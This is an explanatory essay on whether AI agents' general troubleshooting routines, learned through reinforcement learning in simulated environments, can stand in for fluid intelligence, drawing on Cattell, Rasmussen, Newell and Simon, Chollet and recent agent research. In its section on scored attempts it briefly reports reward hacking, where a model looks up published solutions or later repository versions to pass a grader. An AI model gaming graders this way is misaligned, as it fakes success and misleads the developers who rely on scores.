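# Generic troubleshooting routines as a learned substitute for fluid adaptation in AI agents

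## Background: how AI agents are trained and what counts as an unfamiliar obstacle

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training makes the actions of successful attempts more likely. Agents trained this way learn general troubleshooting routines, such as reading error messages, consulting documentation, searching, retrying and testing guesses. These routines do not depend much on the subject matter, and some people argue that they will get an agent past most obstacles it has never met, even if the agent is poor at forming new concepts. If they are right, weakness at novel problems limits agents less than it seems to. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what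 the training contains and on what "novel" means.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. The harness carries out each tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) summarises this division of labour as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness".

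Suppose a user asks an agent why a script that adds up monthly spending has stopped working. The bank has changed the format of its file, but nobody has told the agent. The model sends a command to run the script, and the harness returns an error because the program cannot find a column called "amount". The model then requests the first few lines of the bank's file, which show that the column is now called "value". It changes one word in the script, runs it again, gets a total and reports the fix.

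The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the agent works. The agent's findings about the bank's file exist only as text in the prompt. The prompt grows with every tool call and has a maximum length, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when space runs out. Some harnesses also let the agent save notes for later sessions. Without such notes, the agent has to discover the renamed column again in the next session.

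Failures reach the model as text, just as successes do, and it can learn to use error messages only if its environment supplies them. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes ToRL, an experiment in which researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. When the code crashed, the researchers gave the model the last line of the error message for use in its next attempt.

### Learning from scored attempts

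Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI labs and training-environment companies for the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual set-up. Someone writes a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, and a grader, such as a set of tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. The common methods compare attempts at the same task, so a single attempt is of little use. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had their models try each task eight times. If two of the eight attempts pass, the update tends to make the actions in those two more likely and the actions in the other six less likely. These methods add the comparison to the basic policy-gradient formula, which weights each attempt only by its own score.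 Over thousands of tasks, the actions that recur in successful attempts become habits.

Graders mostly score the outcome of an attempt. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents on several kinds of work together. In its software-repair tasks, a verification script gives a score of 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it does not. Its office tasks give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.70 or higher counts as full success. Neither score identifies which actions helped. When an attempt succeeds, a useful step such as opening the log file gets credit, but so does any useless command in the same attempt. Training separates the two only through repetition across many tasks.

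Training reinforces whatever passes the check, including cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this problem, reward hacking, as their main worry. A model might search for the published solution, or look at later versions of the repository, where the bug is already fixed. Scoring can also wrongly penalise an attempt. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), by the maintainers of OpenEnv, a common interface for training environments, describes a project that taught a model to paint watercolours with code. The scoring system sometimes timed out and returned zero, so the training treated a technical failure as a bad painting. The developer had to exclude those attempts.

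If all attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from it because there is nothing to compare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. For part of the training described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek similarly kept only tasks that the model had solved at least once in 100 tries. This kind of training therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally. But tasks the model never solves at first can come within reach after it has trained on easier ones, so one interviewee suggested including some with a pass rate of zero.

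### From mathematics to simulated offices

Developers started with mathematics and programming problems because their answers are easy to check. According to Barber and Denain, the current wave of reinforcement learning began with OpenAI's o1 model, which trained on both. In a 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning from checkable rewards the major new stage of training. He observed that models "spontaneously develop strategies" for solving problems, such as breaking them into intermediate steps and going back and forth.

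In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek reported training agents on 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software repairs, 5,908 problems that required running code, and 4,417 general tasks. An automatic process built 1,827 small artificial environments for the general tasks, and DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. In one, the agent plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under a budget that changes with the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets these constraints takes a long search, but a short program can check it.

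Training later expanded to business software. Barber and Denain report that agents now practise on copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, among other software, with prices of roughly $200 to $2,000 for a single task. Quality varies a lot, and a researcher at one lab complained to them about many buggy imitation websites that are useless for training.

The range of training environments widened quickly during 2026. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to use tools in more than 150 simulated domains. The training emphasized rewards for recovering from tool errors and randomized the names of tools and parameters so that the model could not rely on memorized interfaces. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) combines bug fixing, web search and business applications in one training framework; for the business applications, the grader inspects the application's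 data after the agent has finished. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) describes how to rebuild environments from recordings of earlier agent sessions, a method that yielded 37,300 environments. By November, *Maco-RL* was combining email, calendars and documents with software repair and Linux command-line work.

Companies now sell simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on a San Francisco startup that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, human resources and healthcare administration, so that AI labs can train agents there by trial and error. The startup's graders check both the result and how the agent reached it.

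DeepSeek's account of its September 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), suggests why companies spend money this way. The company left its training algorithm essentially unchanged and worked on tasks and environments, to which it attributes nearly all of the improvement from this stage of training. This is one developer's judgment of its own model, but it is consistent with the rest of the industry's spending, which keeps adding to the situations agents have practised on.

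### New tasks, new environments and unforeseen obstacles

People use "unfamiliar" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The mildest unfamiliar obstacle is a new task in a known environment. For example, an agent trained in an online shop may have to find a product it has never looked for, using the same buttons and pages. Xi and colleagues tested a version of this with small open models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the easier tasks in a simulated shop, and its success on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. New tasks can still be difficult in a familiar environment. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in a calendar environment built by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers, but about 40% of the time when the same task described the calendars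 in ordinary language. The software was the same, but the agents also had to work out which calendars the task meant.

A new environment is a bigger change than a new task. Xi and colleagues define it by differences in the background knowledge an agent needs, what it observes and the actions it can take. An agent trained in the online shop might be placed in a text-based household, where it has to walk between rooms and open cupboards. Its knowledge of search pages would not help there, but a habit of checking what each action did might. Xi and colleagues found in their experiments that training helped much less in new environments than on new tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out that commercial agents often train in a narrow set of environments and are then deployed in a far broader one.

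Another kind of obstacle is one that nobody anticipated. It can appear anywhere, even in software the agent has used many times, such as when a supplier renames a field overnight, two manuals contradict each other, or a server returns last week's prices without warning. These obstacles are hard to study because benchmark designers have to anticipate the problems they include. Researchers can only approximate the situation by keeping certain problems out of training.

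Obstacles that nobody foresaw can also become training material later. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, employees and outside partners used the model in their daily work, and employees reported the cases in which it failed. An automatic process then reconstructed the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions of the failure, and the model trained on the reconstruction. This helps less if many of the obstacles in real work occur only once.

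These categories describe what is new about a situation, but they don't determine how much thinking an obstacle requires or whether it calls for a new concept. The renamed column in the bank's file was unforeseen, yet an agent could fix the problem by reading one error message and opening one file. A puzzle in a familiar game may depend on a rule unlike any the player has seen. To discuss whether an obstacle calls for a new concept, writers on AI have borrowed an old distinction from psychology.

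### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability in 1943. He described fluid ability as a general capacity to "perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", and crystallized ability as "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field" (quoted in Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*). Fluid ability forms these habits, but they can then work without it. Brown traces much of the idea to Donald Hebb, who tested people after brain surgery. One patient, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles. Hebb remarked that without other tests, the man's high score on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, together with his manner and conversation, might have convinced people that his intelligence was intact.

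A language model absorbs a vast amount of human writing, so a right answer may show that it can reason or only that it has seen something similar. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) borrows the terms crystallized and fluid intelligence to address this problem, and sorts chess positions by how close they are to what a model probably saw in training. The online essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* applies the distinction to models in general and treats the two as ends of a scale. A system at the fluid end can "invent new tools and concepts on the fly". The essay's author had once expected that human-level scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, would mean human-level AI, but models came to do very well on the test while staying mediocre at many other things. The author gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence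 will seriously slow AI progress.

These terms do not apply to models exactly as they do to people. A person's habits grow out of their own earlier insight, while a model's may come from the insight of the people who wrote its training text, or from trial and error in a simulated office. Writers also define the terms differently. *Knowledge, reasoning, and superintelligence* uses "crystallized" for whatever a system can do with very little computation and "fluid" for whatever it gains by thinking for longer. An agent that works through a standard checklist for an hour is showing fluid intelligence by that definition, but may be showing a habit by Cattell's. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of abstract reasoning, instead ties intelligence to how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

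The distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence is harder to apply to agents, because the habits they learn in training need not be tied to a particular subject. A reader of the essay on crystallized intelligence suggested that varied agent training may crystallize rules of thumb for exploring and for updating on what the agent finds. Such a habit would be crystallized in Cattell's sense, since it was learned earlier, but the agent would use it to deal with new things. This raises the question of how much it matters whether an agent can form new concepts if it can get past obstacles by looking things up, retrying and testing.

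## What a troubleshooting routine is and how it differs from fluid adaptation

A troubleshooting routine requires a signal that something has failed, a stock of candidate remedies, and trials that can be repeated with little effort or risk. The agent that repaired the spending script had all three. It received an error message, it could think of reasons why a column might be missing, and it could easily and safely run the script again. If the bank had kept the column's name but switched the amounts from euros to cents, the script would have run normally and printed a total a hundred times too large, and the agent would have had no reason to look for a fault. If the script had made payments instead of adding them up, running it again as a test would have been reckless.

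An agent using a troubleshooting routine can fix a fault without understanding it, as long as one of the routine's remedies works. Fluid adaptation requires the agent to form a concept or model of the situation that it did not already have.

People use such routines too. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, analysed 40 records of electronics technicians describing their thinking as they looked for faults. In an ordinary workshop, they took measurements in rapid succession and judged each one separately, with only a rough idea of how the particular instrument worked. When measuring was unpleasant or risky, they reasoned carefully about the system instead. They also kept to their familiar search when thinking carefully about the evidence would have been quicker. They could evidently reason about the system, but the routine saved them the effort. It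 is less clear what an AI agent can do once it has tried every step of its routine.

### Weak methods

Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, described problem solving in their Turing Award lecture (1976) as generating possible solutions until one passes a test. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, illustrate this "generate and test" method with a combination safe. If the safe is well designed, the only way in is to try combinations until it opens.

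The method works on any such safe, but it is slow because a four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations. A burglar who knows that the owner uses a birthday needs to try at most 366, but the trick may be useless on the next safe. Bennett and Dietterich describe the general trade-off that building knowledge of the answer into the generator makes a method faster but narrower.

AI researchers call methods that need little knowledge of the task "weak methods". Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird list more than twenty in *SOAR* (1987), including generate and test, hill climbing (make a move that improves the score) and means-ends analysis (make a move that brings the current state closer to the goal). They say an intelligent system uses weak methods when its knowledge runs out and when it starts on any new kind of problem, because it knows little about the problem yet. People now expect troubleshooting routines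 to help agents in much the same situations.

Newell and colleagues tested this idea with Soar, a program they designed as a basis for general intelligence. They gave it part of a real industrial job, choosing and arranging the components of a computer order. With no guidance on which step to prefer, Soar needed 1,731 decision cycles to finish one small configuration. With two rules of guidance it needed 243, and with eight more it needed 150. The weak method could do the job by itself, but a little knowledge of the subject eliminated most of the cycles.

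However, the researchers had already specified the parts of the job and the moves Soar could make. Soar searched among those moves and could not have detected that the problem needed a different description. Newell and colleagues list "creating representations" among the major abilities Soar still lacked.

An LLM agent starts with much more knowledge than Soar did. It has learned from manuals, forum answers and bug reports, so the first remedies it generates are often good. Its routine is weak in the sense that the steps do not depend on the subject, but the remedies can draw on a great deal of specialist knowledge. It is therefore hard to tell from a successful repair how much the routine contributed.

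*Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* describes *Structured Troubleshooting*, a method of training human technicians that combines a general strategy for finding faults with a breakdown of the particular system into its functions. An AI agent with a good strategy may still need that breakdown, which it could get from its training, from documentation or by working it out.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

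*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored procedure, which may come from experience, instructions or earlier problem solving. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person then states the goal explicitly, considers different plans and tests them, by trial and error or by predicting their effects with a mental model of the system.

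A troubleshooting routine can span more than one of Rasmussen's levels. "If the server is busy, wait and try again" is a rule. An agent can also learn "if nothing familiar works, form a guess and test it" as a rule, but following it leads to the trial and error that he placed at the knowledge-based level. An agent can therefore appear to be reasoning about a system when it is working through a list and has no mental model of the system.

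In Rasmussen's account, people working at the rule-based level treat an indication as a sign that prompts them to choose or adjust a procedure, while at the knowledge-based level they treat it as a symbol that represents something about how the system works and that they can reason with. The same error message can be read either way. An agent that sees "connection refused" might restart the server because that has worked before, or it might infer that the machine is reachable but nothing is listening at that address, and then work out why. Signs help a person choose among existing rules, but Rasmussen argued that they can't be used to create new rules or to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

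His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the operators had alarms and a stock of responses but kept searching that stock for a response it did not contain. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. Another said that the operators had considered several procedures while trying to find the proper one, which "has not been written, in fact."

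### Four kinds of error

The right response to an error depends on its cause. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of tool error and uses them to score how open models react when a call fails.

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A data service is temporarily unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe |
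| Fixable | An edit fails because the "old_string" field is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | A data service refuses access because the agent has no token (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a program ends with an error code | Depends on the context |

The condition attached to transient errors matters, for example, when a request to transfer money times out. The transfer may still have gone through, and a second request could pay the bill twice, so a careful agent checks the account before it retries.

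Developers can state in one sentence what to do about a transient, fixable or unrecoverable error, as Woo and colleagues did for their experiments. They cannot do this for an ambiguous error. For example, a file may be missing because the agent mistyped its name, an earlier step never created it, or the user deleted it. The sensible routine is to collect more evidence, such as by listing the folder's contents, until the agent can classify the error as one of the other kinds. This often works, but it fails if the agent cannot think of the true explanation and so does not know what evidence to collect.

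### What retries and tests can achieve

Repetition alone can make a weak remedy reliable. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds 83% of the time. With ten attempts, this rises to 97%.

But independence is a strong assumption. If a server is down for an hour, five attempts within the same minute of that hour will all fail. If the fault is permanent, no number of attempts will succeed.

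An agent rarely knows whether a fault is permanent or temporary, but each failed retry is evidence that it is permanent. Suppose half of all faults are permanent and the other half have a 30% chance of clearing at each retry. Out of 100 faults, five retries each will fix about 42. Of the 58 that remain, 50 are permanent. After five failed retries, the probability that a fault is permanent has therefore risen from 50% to about 86%. The agent would then do better to try something else, so a good routine limits the number of retries.

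Testing explanations can be far more efficient than retrying. Suppose one of 1,000 possible causes is responsible. Checking them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If the agent can find yes/no tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes, ten tests are enough. Programmers do this when they search 1,000 versions of a program for the change that broke it. Doubling the number of causes adds only one test. The tests need to be reliable, because if each is right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

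Now suppose the real cause is not among the 1,000. The agent tests whether the cause lies in one half of the list, gets a "no", and concludes that it must lie in the other half. The same thing happens at each later test. After ten tests, one cause is left, which the agent has never tested directly and which is not the real one. If the agent tries the remedy for that cause, it will at least discover that something is wrong with the list. But more tests among those 1,000 causes won't find the real one.

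A troubleshooting routine chooses among explanations and remedies that the agent already has, whereas fluid adaptation produces new ones. An agent can also find new ones by looking them up, but this is enough only if somebody else has already had the right idea and written it down.

### A chemistry task

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of a routine at work. The researchers gave models a virtual computer with basic software and internet access, and set them problems in chemistry, physics and other subjects. In one task, the agent had to predict properties of molecules from their names alone.

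The agent first installed RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, but the package would not load because it conflicted with the computer's version of NumPy, a numerical library. By its eighth turn the agent had changed approach and was installing Java. In turn 12 it looked up the latest release of OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. It installed OPSIN in turn 14, and in turn 18 it ran it on the names and obtained a structure.

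This example has all the parts of a routine. The failed import was the signal, the alternative software was a remedy, and installing a package in an isolated virtual computer was safe and took little effort. The steps that Cheng and colleagues print do not include repairing the NumPy conflict, which the agent did not need to do.

The agent did not need a new concept either. The command in turn 12 contained the address of OPSIN's code repository, so by then the agent knew which program it wanted. OPSIN's developers had already done the difficult work of turning the rules of chemical naming into software. If no such program had existed, the agent would have had to write one, which is much harder, but it could still have used published naming rules. It would have had to discover a method only if there had been no known way to get from the name to the structure.

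Without any extra training, six of the seven models Cheng and colleagues tested did better on chemistry with the computer than without it, by 0.5 to 14.4 percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 56.4% to 49.3%. Access to remedies is evidently not enough if a model is bad at choosing and using them.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The chemistry agent had a useful skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has met before. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice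 on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

In Chollet's formal version, an intelligent system interacts with a task and produces a "skill program" that can perform it. For example, the system might be a procedure for training neural networks to play games, and the skill program would be the network trained for one game. The skill program may handle new situations within its task, such as levels it has never played, but Chollet credits the intelligence to the system that produced it.

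He also separates situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. For example, if developers simulate thousands of tool failures while training an agent, it may generalise to a failure it has never seen, partly because they anticipated failures of that sort.

Chollet describes crystallized abilities such as reading and writing as "multipurpose skills", and a troubleshooting routine fits this description well. He would exclude such skills from a test of general intelligence and test what allows a system to acquire them. But multipurpose skills can be valuable. Someone who can read, for example, can use what other people have worked out on almost any subject without having to work it out again.

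In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That narrower claim is enough here. An agent that needs thousands of attempts to master a new kind of obstacle shows less fluid adaptation than one that needs three, even if both eventually master it.

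### Hard cases

A routine may be enough when a software library's interface changes. Woo and colleagues mention "schema drift", a change in the format that a tool expects or returns, among the failures that benchmark designers now introduce on purpose. An agent can deal with a renamed function much as it dealt with the renamed column in the bank's file. A deeper change might alter how the library works, so that a function that used to return its result immediately now returns a placeholder, which the library fills in later. A programmer who has never seen this arrangement may need a new concept to understand it, but an LLM has probably read thousands of explanations of it. The same obstacle can therefore require fluid adaptation from one agent and only recall from another, so classifying it requires knowing what the agent already knew.

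Games that reverse the usual heuristics make a harder test. In a version of chess where controlling the centre, normally good advice, is a disadvantage, an agent that relies on its knowledge of ordinary chess would lose. The better it has learned ordinary chess, the more it may persist in the same mistake. Its losses are a clear signal that something is wrong, and it can easily play more games, but many of the fixes it has learned would now make its play worse.

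Agents might learn to win this game in different ways. One might play 10,000 games and gradually come to avoid the centre, which in Chollet's terms is skill gained through experience. Another might have a general rule to try the opposite when its usual approach keeps failing. That rule would work here, but it could still be a stored routine. A third might lose three games, work out why pieces in the centre are now vulnerable, and use that explanation to find good moves in positions it has never seen. This would be fluid adaptation. We could not tell these agents apart from the win alone. We would learn more from how many games each one needed and how it plays in new positions. It would also be unfair to expect an agent to avoid the trap immediately, since people need time to unlearn good habits too.

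The most difficult case is an agent that explores an unknown world and writes a program to predict how that world behaves. The agent compares the program's predictions with its observations, changes the program where they disagree, and uses it to plan. Later experiments test how well agents can do this, but the method already poses a problem for the idea of a fixed list. It follows the generate-and-test pattern exactly, but its candidates are all possible programs. In a sense, that list is complete, because some program can describe almost any rule the world might have.

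The right program is still hard to find. With 50 possible symbols, there are more than 10³³ strings of only 20 symbols. If an agent could always find a test that ruled out half of the remaining strings, 113 tests would be enough. But no agent can go through so many candidates to design such tests, so it has to think of a promising program first. The relevant list therefore contains the candidates the agent would come up with in the time it has, and fluid adaptation means coming up with good ones that it could not simply recall. An agent that recalls a program because the unknown world resembles a well-known game is using crystallized ability, while an agent that builds a program around a rule it has worked out for itself is adapting fluidly. Chollet similarly counts an engine that writes a program to solve a new puzzle as an intelligent system, and the finished program as a skill.

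### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could object that forming and testing hypotheses is already fluid reasoning. On this view, an agent that guesses why a script failed and checks its guess is doing a modest version of what a scientist does, so it makes no sense to call one a routine and the other intelligence. The objection has good support. Newell and Simon held that a system shows intelligence by arranging its search so that real solutions are likely to appear early. Laird and Newell suggested in *A Universal Weak Method* that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

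Chollet treats the strategies people use to turn experience into knowledge as part of intelligence, and knowledge about the world as an advantage that a fair test must account for. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also helps people acquire skills. A learned habit of isolating one variable at a time could count as either.

The objection is right about the procedure, since a scientist and a troubleshooting agent may go through the same steps, and no particular step marks the point where a routine becomes fluid adaptation. In a January 2025 remark quoted by Willison (2025), Chollet himself treated fluid intelligence as a matter of degree. He said that passing ARC-AGI-1, the first version of his abstract reasoning test, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much.

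A difference of degree can still decide whether an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of thinking of the right explanation in each independent attempt. Over 100 attempts, it has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once, so a patient user could get results by running more of them. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts give only about a 0.01% chance, and the explanation might as well be missing from the list, even though the agent could in principle produce it.

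Researchers can look for this difference by measuring pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If the share keeps rising as k grows, the agent can produce at least some of the missing solutions, and more attempts will help. A flat curve suggests that the remaining tasks need something the agent lacks, but it doesn't prove this, because an agent that succeeds on nearly 1% of attempts could still fail 300 times in a row. A rising curve doesn't prove fluid adaptation either, because the agent may just be slow to recall something it learned in training. To rule this out, researchers have to use problems whose solutions the agent could not have seen or looked up.

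## The argument that routines can replace fluid adaptation, and its critics

Several writers have made parts of the case that troubleshooting routines can stand in for fluid adaptation. The whole case needs four premises:

1. Training on many different tasks rewards habits that help in all of them, such as reading error messages.
2. Agents keep using these habits in environments they never trained on, and the habits still work there.
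3. Most obstacles announce themselves, have an answer on record somewhere, or yield to cheap trials.
4. The remaining obstacles are too rare, or too easy to avoid, to matter much.

If all four premises hold, an agent can do most work while being poor at forming new concepts. But some of them could be true and others false. For example, an agent could read every error message it receives, even in unfamiliar programs, and still fail at a job whose main difficulties don't produce error messages. Researchers can test the first two premises by training agents and moving them to held-out environments. The other two are harder to settle because they depend on which obstacles real work contains and how serious a failure is.

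### Practice in thousands of environments

In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil forecast in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that reinforcement learning across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so it stood to gain if AI labs believed the forecast.

The forecast rests on an analogy with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Before GPT-3, developers took a general model and adjusted it separately for each task. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues thought reinforcement learning was still at the earlier stage. Developers trained models on narrow tasks, and the models' performance fell quickly outside those tasks.

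Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice the change would take. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. To use as much computation on reinforcement learning as labs use on a leading model's initial training, developers would need tasks that would take people roughly 10,000 years. They proposed creating these tasks from existing software. A model would receive a detailed specification of a program and write a new one that behaves identically, which a grader could check by comparing the two. They expected such tasks to teach models to notice their earlier mistakes, recover from them and keep going when a solution only looks good enough.

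The argument relies on these habits, but the forecast is more modest than its title. Barnett and colleagues doubted that copying software would lead to the full automation of work, because a good programmer is not necessarily good at management or at planning outside software. The analogy with GPT-3 is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-3's training text covered almost every subject people write about, whereas an agent that copies programs always has a specification and a correct version to match. Most work has neither, so an agent's habit of checking its own work might carry over, but not if it depends on comparing the work with a correct version.

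A reader who commented on the 2026 essay about crystallized intelligence made a narrower claim, suggesting that rules of thumb for exploration can themselves crystallize. The reader agreed with the essay that models' intelligence is mostly crystallized, and considered exploration and learning from few examples central to AI's effect on research. Someone can therefore believe that agents learn general habits without believing that these habits make fluid adaptation unnecessary.

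The essay's author considered a less hopeful possibility, that models generalise poorly and improve mainly where companies can simulate the work or grade it automatically, as in programming, mathematics and games. Long tasks would then be especially hard, because a model might have learned the right rules of thumb without knowing which to apply or in what order.

### Patel's objection

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees the market for training environments as a bad sign. He points out that people do not rehearse every program they might ever need. He argues that teaching models Excel beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He infers from the labs' spending that they expect their models to remain poor at generalising and at learning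 on the job.

He illustrates this with a dinner conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a standard image-classification problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that employers value human workers because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, and the biologist will have a different small problem next week.

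Patel answers two counterarguments. The first is that labs only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make machines learn efficiently. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that labs also teach models to make PowerPoint slides, which such a researcher would not need to do. The second is that teaching a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for browsers and command lines, but he thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company or situation.

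A better reply is that the purpose of practising in Excel may be to learn how to use software in general. Someone who picks up a new program in an afternoon has usually used a dozen others. If practice with spreadsheets, email and a hospital's booking system teaches an agent to use unfamiliar software, it gives the agent the ability that Patel wants. The disagreement between Patel and Mechanize is then about whether skills transfer between environments. If each new environment makes the next one easier, labs will need to build fewer of them for each new skill; otherwise, Patel is right that labs will have to keep adding skills one at a time.

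This reply is weaker against the macrophage example than against the Excel example. A wrongly labelled dot produces no error message, the laboratory may never have written down how its slides differ from others, and checking a label takes a biologist's time. An agent with good habits could ask the biologist to label twenty dots and explain the difficult ones. It would still have to turn the answers into a rule that works on the next slide, which is a small case of forming a concept.

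### How far knowledge can make up for intelligence

In 2026, Eli Tyre and TsviBT, two writers on AI risk, argued online about whether AI needs fluid intelligence to transform the world. They agreed that current models have little of it, but Tyre thought that "you can make up for moderately weak intelligence with a lot of knowledge." Tyre argued that people can do this to some extent and that models can do it much more, because they can store far more knowledge than any person. Tyre expected such systems to automate nearly all human labour, since most people spend most of their time on routine mental work.

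Tyre used AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to show that a slow learner can still perform strongly. AlphaZero improves much less from each game of Go than a person does, but it can play enough games to become superhuman within hours. For an agent, the equivalent would be a very large amount of practice in simulated offices. This works for Go because the rules are fixed and each game takes few resources to play, but an unforeseen obstacle at work may occur only once.

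TsviBT replied that a model's success at technical work is weak evidence that it can adapt to a new field. People use general intelligence to develop their skills, so a skilled person must have it, but a model can copy those skills from what people have written without acquiring the ability that produced them. TsviBT thought models lacked some of the most important parts of technical thinking, including the ability to approach a new question in a way that eventually leads to understanding. TsviBT did not find the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence especially clear or useful, and preferred to talk about general intelligence.

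They also disagreed about where models' abilities come from. TsviBT attributed nearly all of them to human text, and Tyre attributed most problem-solving ability to reinforcement learning. If Tyre is right, models can learn strategies that nobody has written down, which makes the first premise more plausible. But that wouldn't show that models can form concepts, because AlphaZero's strategies for Go also came from practice and are of no use for anything else.

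How many jobs agents could take over completely depends on how the need for fluid adaptation is distributed. If 2% of all working time requires it, and those hours all fall within a few specialised jobs, agents could take over almost every other job. Tyre imagined something like this, with a small number of geniuses adding the critical insights. If the hours are instead spread evenly, each job contains about 48 minutes of such work in a 40-hour week, and every job still needs someone who can adapt. TsviBT's view is closer to this second case. TsviBT holds that people at the frontier of a field mostly apply skills they already have but also use some general intelligence, and counts a floor manager in a shop among them.

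Tyre's best reply is that even discoveries may need less insight than people think. Progress in deep learning, the technology behind these models, has come largely from tinkering and running many experiments. Large numbers of agents could do the same faster, perhaps with occasional help from a brilliant person, and might find a way to build fluid intelligence itself. TsviBT objected that this reasoning would not explain earlier breakthroughs such as the universal computer. Tyre conceded that it might not, but thought it fit deep learning. AI systems' achievements in mathematics during 2026 also make it hard to maintain that they cannot discover anything. TsviBT more specifically doubts that anyone can infer from success on technical tasks that the remaining ideas are within reach.

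### Chollet's objection

Chollet raised a more basic objection in 2024. He described modern AI's strategy as trying "to prepare for everything, so you never need intelligence." He considered this a terrible strategy because the world keeps changing and training data cannot include what has not happened yet.

Advocates of routines can agree that nobody can foresee every situation, because they claim that a single procedure can cover many, including ones nobody foresaw. For example, an agent could find the bank's renamed column without anyone having foreseen the change.

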